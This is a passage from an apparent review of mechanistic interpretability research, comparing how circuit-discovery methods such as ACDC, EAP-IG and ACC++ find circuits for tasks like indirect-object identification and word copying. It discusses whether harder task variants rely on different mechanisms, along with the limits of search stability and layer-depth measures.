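However, grouping and transfer don't always agree. Llama's two kinds of sum fell into separate groups even though their circuits were interchangeable, so prompts can differ in the edges they use without affecting whether a circuit works. Qwen's comma and full-stop prompts fell into the same groups, even though the full-stop circuit scored 0.53 on comma prompts and the comma circuit scored 1.10. The full-stop circuit scored only 0.45 on its own prompts, so it's likelier that the search found a poor circuit than that Qwen has a special mechanism for lists with full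 stops.

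## Changing the wording and layout of the prompt

In Rai and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 small, swapping the two names at the start of an IOI prompt could hurt a circuit's performance more than adding a third person did, although the model itself handles both name orders equally well. IOI is a good task for studying why layout matters so much, because researchers have a step-by-step account of how GPT-2 small performs it.

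### The 2022 algorithm

The algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022 has three steps: find the names mentioned so far, discard any name that occurs more than once, and output the remaining name. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model detects the repetition at the second "John". Two heads, called Duplicate Token Heads, attend from there to the first "John" and record where it is. Two induction heads get the same information less directly. Earlier heads have marked the word after the first "John" as following that name, and the induction heads attend to the word with this mark.

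The S-Inhibition Heads attend from the last word, "to", mainly to the second "John" (average weight 0.51). They pick up this record and use it to steer the Name Mover Heads away from the first "John". When Wang and colleagues simulated a Name Mover attending to a single name, that name was among the top five predictions over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The detecting heads mostly record the repeated name's position. Patching them with values from prompts that had a different position signal lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads did. Values from prompts with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

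The three steps don't depend on which name comes first, how many sentences there are or which verb the prompt uses, but the heads that carry them out might depend on all of these. Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates. When they replaced a head's output with its average, they computed the average separately for each template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

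Their circuit is also incomplete, even on ordinary prompts. They searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, and the largest gap they found was 3.09, or 87% of the normal logit difference. Evidently, the rest of the model can partly compensate when parts of the circuit are missing.

### Repeating the right name

If "Mary" also occurs twice, the second step discards both names, so a model that followed the three steps literally could only guess. Researchers call such prompts DoubleIO (IO stands for indirect object), or TripleIO if the right name occurs three times.

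GPT-2 small does much better than that, preferring the right name 77% of the time even with the extra sentence "Mary had a good day". A forum post, *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm isn't*, tests a subtler change. It compares 128 prompts such as "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to" with copies that differ only in saying "Cedar Park" instead of "Mary Park".

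| How the right name is repeated | Wrong name preferred, control | Wrong name preferred, right name repeated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an extra sentence (control: the extra sentence names John) | 0.4% | 23.4% | 2.41 |
| In the name of a park (control: "Cedar Park") | 4.6% | 5.5% | 0.23 |

Both tests add one "Mary" to the prompt, but adding it in an extra sentence has about ten times the effect of adding it in the place name "Mary Park". Mary is the subject of the extra sentence, as John is of the next one.

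The attention patterns suggest how this could matter. In the park prompts, the Duplicate Token Heads responded to the second "Mary" about as strongly as they do to a repeated subject, so the model detected the repetition. But the S-Inhibition Heads mostly kept attending to the second "John", so the information that "Mary" was repeated would go largely unused. In the prompts with the extra sentence, Wang and colleagues found that these heads also attended to the second "Mary".

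The model therefore seems to suppress whichever repeated name the S-Inhibition Heads attend to, rather than every repeated name. Ordinary prompts have only one repeated name, so the two rules give the same answer. The 2022 paper could be right about the heads but have described their rule too simply.

This explanation is tentative because the forum post includes no patching, so the attention patterns show where the heads attended but not whether this determined the answer. The effect also varied widely between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.84 around the average fall of 0.23, so repeating the name probably helped in many of them. Neither test rules out that heads outside the circuit help the model recover.

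### A separate circuit for every prompt

Circuit searches usually average over many prompts, which can hide differences between layouts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, instead traced a circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, looks for the information that makes a head attend to one word rather than another. It divides the head's attention score into separate channels:

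score(d, s) = Σₖ σₖ × (x_d · uₖ) × (vₖ · x_s)

Here x_d is the residual stream at the position the head attends from, and x_s is the one at the position it attends to. Each channel k has a strength σₖ and two directions, uₖ and vₖ, and raises the score when the two positions contain matching information along those directions. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels.

The tracing starts with the components that directly raise the score of the correct name. For each attention head among them, the method lists what every earlier component wrote into each channel. It ranks these contributions, called signals, by their effect on the head's attention, then removes them in order, largest effect first, until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit. The method then repeats this for the heads that sent them, working back towards the input.

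All this takes a single run of the model and no corrupted prompt. So a difference between two layouts can't come from corrupting one more heavily than the other, as it might in Rai and colleagues' comparison of prompts with two and three people.

Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, ABBA and BABA. A is the right answer and B is the person giving something. "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to Mary" is ABBA, and the same sentence starting with "John and Mary" is BABA. They traced the circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly, then grouped the circuits by Jaccard distance (one minus the overlap), counting both the edges and the channels each circuit used.

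In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups by name order, ABBA and BABA, although the grouping method did not use the order labels. The 15 wordings formed no clear groups within either order. Neither order is harder by construction, since both use the same names, length and rule.

The two groups of circuits could separate cleanly and still share most of their signals, as long as a few signals always differed. Across the models, the groups were clearer when the researchers counted channels than when they counted only edges, or only heads and MLP blocks. The layout therefore shows up more clearly in the information that components exchange than in which components take part.

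### What name order changes

Franco and colleagues compared the most typical circuit from each group. The BABA prompt was "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", and the ABBA prompt was "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to".

The ABBA and BABA circuits had much in common. Head 5.9 (head 9 in layer 5) received almost identical signals in both. Several early MLP blocks in each circuit also marked the right answer as a proper noun, which helped later heads find it. Sometimes different heads played the same role. For example, head 3.2 in the BABA circuit received nearly the same signals as head 4.7 in the ABBA circuit.

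The clearest difference was in head 9.9, one of the Name Movers from the 2022 circuit. It copied the answer in both cases, but the signals that directed its attention from the word "to" pointed in roughly opposite directions.

Franco and colleagues used a language model to describe each signal, based on the texts in which it was strongest. In the BABA circuit, four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Head 8.6, an S-Inhibition Head, writes a matching signal at "to", so head 9.9 attends to "Kelly". The same signal is strong in computer code where "a2" follows "a1" or "y" follows "x". In ABBA prompts, the answer is the first name, so this cue would lead to the wrong name. The model seems to rely instead on more general cues about parallel structures and repetition.

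Franco and colleagues conclude that the model identifies the name by distinct mechanisms in the two orders. But one mechanism could also produce both of the opposite signals, as two values of one variable. In the 2022 account, the S-Inhibition Heads' output steers the Name Movers away from one name's position. That position is the first name in BABA prompts and the second in ABBA prompts, so the signal would be opposite in the two orders.

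Wang and colleagues' experiments with inverted signals support this. They inverted the position signal to the Name Movers so that it put the repeated name in the other name's place, as if the order were swapped. This was enough to make GPT-2 small rank the wrong name above the right one. The Name Movers can therefore use the position signal in the same way for both orders.

One variable probably doesn't explain everything, though. If the signals were just reversed, the signals at the name that head 9.9 attends to would also be opposite, but they were nearly unrelated. The four heads that mark the second item also have no obvious counterpart in the ABBA circuit. The model most likely uses a shared mechanism for steering attention, plus cues that depend on the order.

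The details call for caution, partly because the two typical prompts differ in wording and number of sentences as well as name order, although wording had little effect on the grouping in GPT-2 small. Only 63% of a large sample of signals in that model had automatic descriptions that fitted their strongest examples significantly better than random text. The method also traces what MLP blocks send to attention heads, but not what caused the blocks to send it. Removing some of the traced signals often affected performance on IOI, but Franco and colleagues don't report removing the "second item" signal to test whether this reduces performance only on BABA prompts.

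### Other models and other languages

The layout features that matter differ between models. In Pythia-160M, an open model about the size of GPT-2 small, the circuits grouped by wording instead of name order. For example, "working at the store" and "commuting to the station" led to slightly different circuits. The second phrase gives the prompt two uses of "to", and only the last one introduces the recipient. An additional use of head 4.5 seems to help the model distinguish the two. Most of the other heads did the same things in both circuits, with only the names and objects changed.

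Gemma-2 2B, the model from the addition studies, showed no clean grouping by name order or wording. The two orders tended somewhat to separate, but several groups mixed both. Even between two similar wordings, some heads appeared in both typical circuits but received unrelated signals. Checking for an effect of name order in GPT-2 small would therefore not tell a researcher what to check for in Gemma.

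Franco and colleagues also translated IOI prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. In Gemma-2 2B, they grouped by language only. Most heads and MLP blocks were active in all four languages, but some signals between them were specific to one language. The circuits for closely related languages tended to be more alike (the correlation with genetic distance was 0.88 in mGPT), but four languages give only six pairs to compare.

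### An unrelated task with most of the same heads

Rewording a prompt can change its circuit, so it is useful to know, for comparison, how similar the circuits for different tasks are. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares IOI with a task called Colored Objects in GPT-2 Medium. In Colored Objects, the model might read that a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter are on a table, and then have to name the colour of the pencil.

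Path patching identified the most important heads for each task, and 25 of 32 (78%) were shared. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy the answer. But the repeated name in IOI is the one to avoid, while the repeated word in Colored Objects, "pencil", marks where to find the answer. Three "content gatherer" heads pass on this information, in place of the three inhibition heads and one other head from the IOI circuit.

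So two tasks can share 78% of a model's important heads even if the model uses the same information in opposite ways for each. The same overlap between a short and a long version of a task doesn't by itself show that the model follows the same rule for both.

The overlap is larger than we would expect between any two circuits. When Merullo and colleagues looked at completing a year with a later one, only 3 of the 18 components in that task's circuit also belonged to the IOI circuit. For naming capital cities, it was 4 of 16. They warn that there is no settled way to decide which components belong to a circuit, so these figures are rough. The figures also count heads and other components rather than edges, so they can't be compared directly with the edge overlaps that Rai and colleagues report.

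The 78% figure may not hold for larger models either. A preliminary check compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the answer in each task. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But in GPT-2 XL, five of the ten IOI heads still did the same kind of job on Colored Objects. Larger models have more heads that can do a given job, so low overlap in these models is weaker evidence of a different method.

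GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the Colored Objects prompts right. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. When the researchers made these heads and one other attend only to the wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The Name Movers then paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit. The intervention required knowing which colours were wrong, so it isn't a way of improving the model. But it shows that a model can have the heads it needs for a task and still fail because a few heads receive poor information.

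### Comparing two people with three

When a harder variant has a different circuit, these results make it hard to attribute the difference to difficulty. A review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), gives the opening of a three-person prompt: "Friends Isaac, Lucas, and Lauren went to the office." If it continued with "Lucas and Lauren gave a ring to", the answer would be Isaac. This prompt has one more person than the usual one about Mary and John, but it also adds a sentence, a comma-separated list and a second giver.

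A prompt with three people also has more possible name orders. With two people, the answer can come first or second, but with three it can come first, second or third, and the two givers can appear in either order, which makes six arrangements. Any cue that identifies the second of two names, such as the one in GPT-2 small's BABA circuit, would be much less useful with three names. Comparing three-person prompts with only two-person BABA prompts might therefore show a change of mechanism that comparing them with only two-person ABBA prompts would not.

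Mixing the orders can still hide edges that the model uses in only one of them. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), for instance, defines IOI as an equal mix of ABBA and BABA prompts, which prevents either order from dominating. But if a circuit search averages over the mix, an edge used in only one order gets half the score it would get in that order alone, and may fall below the cutoff. With six arrangements, the scores would be diluted further. Finding a circuit for each order separately is safer.

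A better comparison would keep the layout fixed and change only the number of people the model has to rule out. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they compared two extra sentences that differed only in whom they were about. For three people, one could use these two prompts:

- Harder: "Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office. Lucas and Lauren gave a ring to"
- Easier: "Isaac, Lucas and colleagues went to the office. Lucas and friends gave a ring to"

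The answer is Isaac in both prompts, and his name is in the same place. The prompts have the same number of words and sentences, and they also line up token for token if each changed word is a single token. But the harder prompt has two repeated names to rule out, and the easier one has only Lucas. Both prompts can be corrupted the same way, by replacing "Lucas" with "Isaac" in the second sentence, which changes the answer from Isaac to Lucas. This would avoid changing one name in the easy prompts and two in the hard ones.

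The difference between the two circuits needs a baseline. Swapping Isaac and Lucas in the first sentence of the easier prompt, while leaving the second sentence unchanged, changes the layout without making the prompt harder. If the circuits for the easier and harder prompts differ no more than the circuits for these two orders, there is no reason to attribute their difference to the extra person. If they differ much more, difficulty becomes a more plausible explanation, although two searches on the same kind of prompt can also return different circuits.

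The result might still be specific to one sentence, particularly in a model like Pythia-160M, where an extra "to" is enough to change the circuit. A researcher could check this by rewording the easier and harder prompts without changing the correct next word, repeating the comparison for each rewording, and seeing whether the extra person changes the circuit in the same way every time. *Beyond Patching* (2026) provides examples of this kind of rewording, with five for each prompt in ten interpretability tasks and 15 for each IOI prompt.

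## When circuits look different but compute the same thing

Circuit searches on two sets of prompts can pick out different connections even when the model does the same thing on both. Before concluding that a longer version of a task has its own mechanism, researchers need to know how much of the difference between the circuits comes from the search itself. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* investigates this with a copying task that keeps the same rule while changing the words. It uses the term "phantom specialization" for circuits that have different structures but compute the same thing.

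### Copying common and rare words

The model reads five words, then a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to predict the sixth. In a shortened version, "lamp river coat stone ... lamp river coat", the answer is "stone". The rule is always to find the earlier sequence and copy the word that came next.

The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the Pile, the training text of the Pythia models. Each band had 703 lowercase words with the same mix of lengths, and each prompt used words from only one band. In a control condition, prompts used words from all four bands, with common words chosen more often. For each of the five conditions, the researchers generated three separate sets of prompts. They ran ACDC, the method that deletes edges one at a time, on each set in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which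 gave 75 circuits. They used the same ACDC threshold for every condition within a model.

Rare words made copying much less reliable only in the smallest model, whose accuracy was 30% in the rarest band and 67% in the most common one. The four larger models scored at least 92.9% in every band, so word rarity had little effect on their accuracy. But all five models reached their answer later when the words were rare, 78% to 90% of the way through their layers, compared with 61% to 72% for common words.

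The circuits did differ between bands. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were bigger. In the 1.4B model, they contained 3.2% of all edges, compared with 2.5% for the most common words. Circuits from the same band also overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032 depending on the model. These gaps were statistically reliable, but they may not mean that the models have special connections for rare words. In the 1.4B model, even two circuits from the same band had an average overlap of only 0.385, so most of the difference between circuits from different bands came from repeating the search with new prompts.

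### What the extra edges do

To find out whether the differences mattered, the researchers counted how many of the five conditions each edge appeared in. They called edges found in all five the "universal core" and edges found in only one "band-specific."

In the 1.4B model, the universal core recovered 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges specific to one band raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by one point. So edges that ACDC found only with rare words helped the model copy common words almost as much as rare ones. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band the edges came from.

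In every model above 70M parameters, the circuits also kept nearly all their accuracy without the band-specific edges. Adding only the edges found in at least three conditions to the universal core closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuit. When the researchers ran the search three times on each band, about 1% of band-specific edges appeared in all three searches, compared with 57% to 82% of core edges. Yet circuits from different searches on the same band worked equally well on each other's prompts.

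The edges did keep a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own band. The researchers suspect that this comes from the corrupted values they put into the deleted edges, because the advantage shrank to at most 1.2 points when they used zeros instead. However, zeros also reduced the larger models to near-chance accuracy, which left hardly any advantage to measure. With average values, the advantage was no longer statistically significant, but it was bigger in the three largest models, at 5 to 7 points. The edges could therefore still make a small specialised contribution.

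Whole circuits transferred better from rare words to common words than the reverse. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92.1% of the prompts in the two more common bands right, while circuits from the common bands got 71.7% of the rare-word prompts right. The researchers attribute this difference to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits.

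A second task supports this explanation. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" when a noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb. The circuits for rare words weren't consistently larger, and in four of the five models, circuits transferred better in the opposite direction from the first task. The other main results replicated. Edges specific to one band were 94% to 99% as useful on other bands, and the edges shared by most conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

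The researchers also took the residual stream at the last position of one copying prompt and put it into a prompt with words from another band. In models of 160M and above, the output matched the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

The swap is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it seems, because it worked best late in the model, at layer 23 of 24 in the 410M version. By then, the vector may already contain the finished answer, as it did when Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched their lists one layer too late. If so, the swap would show only that the model represents its answer the same way for rare and common words, and the model could still use different mechanisms to find it.

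### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

How different two circuits look also depends on how researchers run them. Suppose a search keeps one of an attention head's 200 outgoing edges. In edge-level evaluation, the head's normal output travels along that one edge, and the other 199 carry corrupted values. In source-level evaluation, the normal output travels along all 200, because the head is the source of at least one kept edge.

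Source-level evaluation can make an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect. It measured the accuracy of the copying circuits' universal core as 22 points higher than edge-level evaluation did in the 70M model, and 85 points higher in the 1.4B model. The core deliberately leaves out many useful edges, so the accuracy of published circuits isn't necessarily overstated by as much. The 1.4B model's full circuits already averaged 88% at edge level, which leaves much less room for source-level evaluation to overstate their accuracy.

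Source-level evaluation can also hide a difference between variants. If a list of heads found on short sums also works on long sums, the heads may be using edges that the search on short sums never selected, and those could be the extra edges that long sums need. Two circuits that use different edges from the same heads also look identical at source level. Studies that compare only lists of heads, such as Merullo and colleagues' comparison of IOI with Colored Objects, can't detect either problem.

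### Two rules in one small model

Tests that find no difference are informative only if they can detect a real one. As a positive control, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated which rule applied. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what came next. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and give a fixed answer it had memorized for that word.

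Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Before looking for circuits, the researchers checked whether the rules relied on different components. In six models, switching off the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but left the memorized answers intact, and switching off the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse.

The researchers then ran the main study's circuit search and transfer tests on these six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. Adding the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

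So the tests can distinguish two mechanisms that use clearly separate parts of a model. The control was an easy case, because one rule depended on attention heads and the other on MLP blocks. A harder version of a task might use mostly the same heads but add a few more or weight them differently, and the control does not show that the tests would detect this.

In the copying study, the tests had an 80% chance of detecting a same-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, so they could have missed smaller effects. They also couldn't detect whether a model uses an edge at one text position for rare words and at another for common words, because ACDC keeps or deletes an edge at every position at once. In a rough check, the positions where edges mattered differed slightly more between bands than between repeated searches. The researchers also didn't test whether a component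 sends different information for rare words, as Franco and colleagues found some heads do when the layout of a prompt changes.

### Why pruning finds different routes

Suppose a model can send the copied word to the output by route A or route B, and either is enough. ACDC tests A first and removes it, because B still works and the output barely changes. It then keeps B, because deleting B as well would break the answer. With slightly different prompts, deleting A might change the output just enough to cross the threshold. ACDC would then keep A and might delete B. The two circuits would contain different routes, although the model could be using both routes in the same way on both sets of prompts.

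*All Circuits Lead to Rome* shows this sensitivity in GPT-2 small. On IOI, the researchers changed only the order in which ACDC visited the attention heads within each layer. The resulting circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them.

The copying study gives more direct evidence that small differences determine which edges survive. When the researchers ranked edges with EAP-IG, 59% to 84% of the band-specific edges fell below the cutoff for a circuit of the same size. The core edges were mostly well above it. ACDC therefore seems to keep the important edges consistently and to vary in which marginal ones it keeps.

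Larger models probably have more alternative routes. Edges in the universal core made up 74% of a circuit in the 70M model but 27% in the 1.4B model, even though transfer between bands was at least as good in the larger model. This is another reason to be cautious about treating low overlap as evidence of different mechanisms in larger models, including the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that Rai and colleagues used to compare variants.

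The experiments directly support two explanations for the differences: the search is unstable, and several different circuits can each be sufficient. They don't prove that the models contain fully independent routes. To show that, researchers would have to switch off several circuits one by one and in combination.

### Nearly separate circuits for one task

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also looked for circuits that overlap as little as possible. The researchers searched for what they call sheaves, sets of edges that can do a task even when every other edge carries zeros. After finding one sheaf, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

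For IOI, this produced two sheaves, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. They shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Both sheaves gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt. The method also found pairs with low overlap for other tasks, mostly in grammar.

The researchers argue that such alternatives are active whenever the model does the task, unlike the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found, which mostly take over when the main heads fail. But running each sheaf alone doesn't show that the model normally uses both. When the researchers removed the first sheaf from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second sheaf's edges were still in place. So either the second sheaf can't work without the 96 shared edges, or the model's remaining edges interfere with it. In both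 cases, the sheaves aren't independent routes that can replace each other.

Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one sheaf when the search was repeated 20 times, only 11 appeared in all of them. The researchers take this as evidence against a common mechanism. However, those 11 edges alone achieved over 90% accuracy, which suggests that they account for much of the performance.

They then reduced the 11 edges to three, and the circuit still got 86.7% of the prompts right. The three edges take each word through the first MLP block, into head 10.7 as content to copy, and from there to the output. Nothing in the prompt reaches the head's query or key, so the words can't influence where it attends. Wang and colleagues had found that this head normally lowers the scores of names it attends to. If it lowers the score of every name it reads, the name that occurs twice probably loses more,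 leaving the right name with the higher score.

That would be a much cruder method than the one Wang and colleagues traced in the full model, where the same head makes the right answer less likely. A small set of edges can therefore be enough to do a task without showing how the model normally does it.

Setting a stricter standard for circuits also reduces how many different ones qualify. With another search method, Edge Pruning, the overlap between circuits was as low as 0.06 when they only had to give the right name, but no lower than 0.34 when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary.

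### Using one prompt's circuit on another

Some differences between circuits have causes other than an unstable search. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) separate the effect of drawing new prompts from the effect of rephrasing them.

A new method, CEAP, reduces the first effect by changing how EAP-IG scores edges. EAP-IG multiplies an internal value's total change by its average gradient over several steps between the corrupted and the clean prompt. If the value changes only in the last step, when the output no longer depends on it, EAP-IG still gives it a score based on the gradients in the earlier steps. CEAP multiplies each step's gradient by the change in that step, so the value scores zero. Across repeated samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another about as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more.

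Even with better scoring, wording still affected the circuits. In GPT-2 small, circuits for individual "is or are"-type prompts formed two groups based on the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates and that finding one circuit that covers a whole task may be impossible.

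Low overlap alone can't establish that two circuits compute different things, as the copying study shows. But Wu and colleagues also found a circuit that favoured plural verbs on one prompt, and when they patched it in another prompt to produce the same effect, the model favoured singular verbs instead. This is a single case, and the same components might carry opposite signals in the two sentences. Still, the circuit from the first prompt can't replace one that favours plural verbs on the second.

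Faithfulness scores also varied widely between prompts, even when each prompt had its own circuit. On one prompt, a circuit with 31 edges missed a perfect score of 1 by 0.27, but some larger circuits missed it by about 80. The worst scores mostly came from prompts on which the full model had only a weak preference, and a weak preference makes faithfulness scores unstable.

Wu and colleagues also found that when the model's preference was weaker, the most important edges contributed much less, while the minor edges contributed nearly as much as before. A circuit of a fixed size therefore captured a smaller share of the total. If a harder variant weakens the model's preference, it may need a larger circuit to capture the same share, even though the mechanism stays the same. This might also help explain why rare words had larger circuits, although the copying study didn't test it.

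### Components, neurons and search methods

The size of the parts that researchers compare can also determine whether circuits look alike. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the most important 10% of the model's parts. They defined a task's circuit as the parts selected for at least half of its prompts.

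They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and once with individual neurons:

| EAP-IG circuits | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and blocks were stable from prompt to prompt but hardly specific to a task. For example, removing the addition circuit typically damaged a different task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, 14 of them MLP blocks. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their tasks, but most of their neurons changed from one prompt to the next.

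Comparing short and long sums could therefore suggest a shared mechanism at the level of heads and blocks but separate mechanisms at the level of neurons, even if the model adds both in the same way. The circuits may share many heads and blocks only because the model needs those components for almost everything. If models add with a bag of heuristics, as Nikankin and colleagues propose, we would expect even two sums of the same length to share few neurons.

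The choice of search method affected the overlap between circuits more than the choice of task did. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 at the level of heads and blocks. When EAP-IG and another method, relevance patching, were applied to the same task, their circuits had an overlap of only 0.23. A difference between variants is therefore meaningful only if the same method finds both circuits, and it's more convincing if a second method finds the same difference. Li and Subramani removed components by setting them to zero, but their conclusions also held when they replaced them with average values.

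### When a task needs more steps

Copying rare words takes no more steps than copying common ones, so the result is only limited evidence about longer tasks. It most weakens claims based only on comparing edges, such as Sun's claim about families of sums. Llama's circuits for two- and three-number sums look like a case of phantom specialization, because they overlapped little but were interchangeable in Rai and colleagues' tests.

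Failed transfer is harder to explain this way. If two circuits differ only in which of several equivalent routes they contain, each should work on the other's prompts. Llama's two-person IOI circuit did much worse on three-person prompts than the circuit found on those prompts, perhaps because it lacks components for ruling out a second name.

However, the copying study shows that transfer can work better in one direction than the other even when the rule and the number of steps stay the same. A one-way failure is therefore weak evidence of a new mechanism, and failures in both directions are rare. Rai and colleagues' circuits were all the same size, but that size may have worked better for the two-person prompts.

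One small experiment in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did change the length of the prompt. In Pythia-160M, the researchers removed the ten unrelated words between the two sequences and compared circuits for the short and long prompts:

| | Accuracy on short prompts | Accuracy on long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit from short prompts | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Circuit from long prompts | 88.9% | 92.4% |
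| Full model | 88.4% | 98.7% |

The researchers report a transfer efficiency of 96.7%, which is the circuits' average accuracy on the other kind of prompt divided by their average accuracy on their own. The circuit from long prompts transferred better than the circuit from short prompts. It did better on both kinds of prompt, by 12 points on the long ones. This resembles the one-way transfer in IOI, although both versions of this task need only one lookup and the full model did better on the longer prompts.

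A better test would increase the number of lookup steps. Researchers could give the model a list of links such as "lamp leads to river" and "river leads to coat", then ask where "lamp" leads after one, two or three steps. Every prompt could contain the same number of links to keep the layout fixed. Researchers could then search for circuits several times at each number of steps, and add the edges found only for three steps to the edges common to all the circuits. If the added edges improved one-step and three-step answers equally, they would probably be alternative routes for the same computation. If they improved only the three-step answers, and did so in repeated searches, the extra steps would probably depend on their own components.

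## Whether harder problems use more layers or special attention heads

A transformer has to do a multi-step lookup in successive layers, because an attention head can read only what earlier layers wrote. If the model works out in layer 10 that "lamp" leads to "river", only a later layer can look up where "river" leads. So we might expect problems with more steps to use more layers. But the number of layers doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of steps, because a model could join neighbouring links in pairs and then join the results, covering ten links in four rounds.

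Each layer also has its own weights, so a model that repeats a lookup in a later layer uses different heads to do it. Its circuit changes even if the step is the same.

### Reciting and recalling

An informal experiment in 2022 hinted that simpler completions need fewer layers. It used GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, and about 40 prompts of three kinds. The experimenter added random noise to one word, then restored the model's internal values one at a time to see where this brought the answer back. That shows roughly when information from the word reaches the end of the prompt:

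| Kind of prompt | Example | Layers where the information moved |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | ".co." followed by "uk" | about 7–13 |
| Familiar English phrase | "From Wikipedia, the free" followed by "encyclopedia" | about 15–22 |
| Fact | "The capital city of Wales is called" followed by "Cardiff" | about 25–35 |

The model was usually less confident about the facts than about the recited phrases, which could also affect the timing. And reciting a phrase and recalling a fact are different tasks, so the result provides little evidence about harder versions of one task.

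### Depth scores

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this idea on problems graded by difficulty, mainly with Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time, passing the residual stream on unchanged, and measured how much later layers' outputs changed. On ten grade-school maths problems, layers in the first half of the model strongly affected later layers. Layers in the second half had little effect on one another, although skipping them changed the model's predictions as much as skipping earlier ones. They also had almost no effect on later positions in the text, apart from a few layers at the very top. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly adjusts next-token probabilities and doesn't produce intermediate results for further use.

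They then summarised each set of problems with a depth score:

d = Σ l × (e_l / Σ e_m)

Here l is a layer's number, e_l is the effect of skipping it, and the sum of e_m is the total effect of all layers. If only layers 10 and 20 had an effect, and their effects were equal, the score would be 15. If layer 30 also had the same effect as each of them, the score would be 20.

The problems came from MATH, a set of maths problems with difficulty ratings, and MQuAKE, whose questions require the model to chain a known number of facts. The test used 20 problems for each difficulty level and each number of facts, and the depth score didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of facts.

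They also examined single problems in Llama 3.1 8B by erasing the information the model held at one token, layer by layer. If the model worked through a sum in order, the numbers needed for the last step should stay important until later layers. But in the arithmetic example, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the model. The result was less clear for a two-step factual question.

Csordás and colleagues infer that models process everything with "a fixed circuit on a fixed computation budget". Their results are better evidence for the fixed budget than for the fixed circuit, since two problems could use different heads in the same layers and get the same score. The score also counts only effects on later positions, so it would miss an extra step taken in late layers at the last position, just before the model gives a one-token answer.

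Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tested 12 Qwen-2.5 models and their relatives on choosing the ending of a short passage (HellaSwag), grade-school maths (GSM8K) and high-school contest maths (AIME24). One measure is the layer where the model switches from mostly erasing information in the residual stream to mostly strengthening it. In Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers, this was layer 43 for HellaSwag and layer 46 for both kinds of maths. Two other measures use the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an earlier layer into token scores as if that layer were the last, to identify the layer where these scores start to resemble the final prediction.

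Hu and colleagues conclude that models don't use more depth for harder problems. But on the first measure, contest maths was one to four layers deeper than HellaSwag in seven of the 12 models and never shallower. Subject matter may explain this, because contest maths wasn't consistently deeper than grade-school maths. The logit lens measures showed no consistent rise either, and they can be erratic. In one small model, the estimated depths for the three tasks were layers 20, 1 and 24. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

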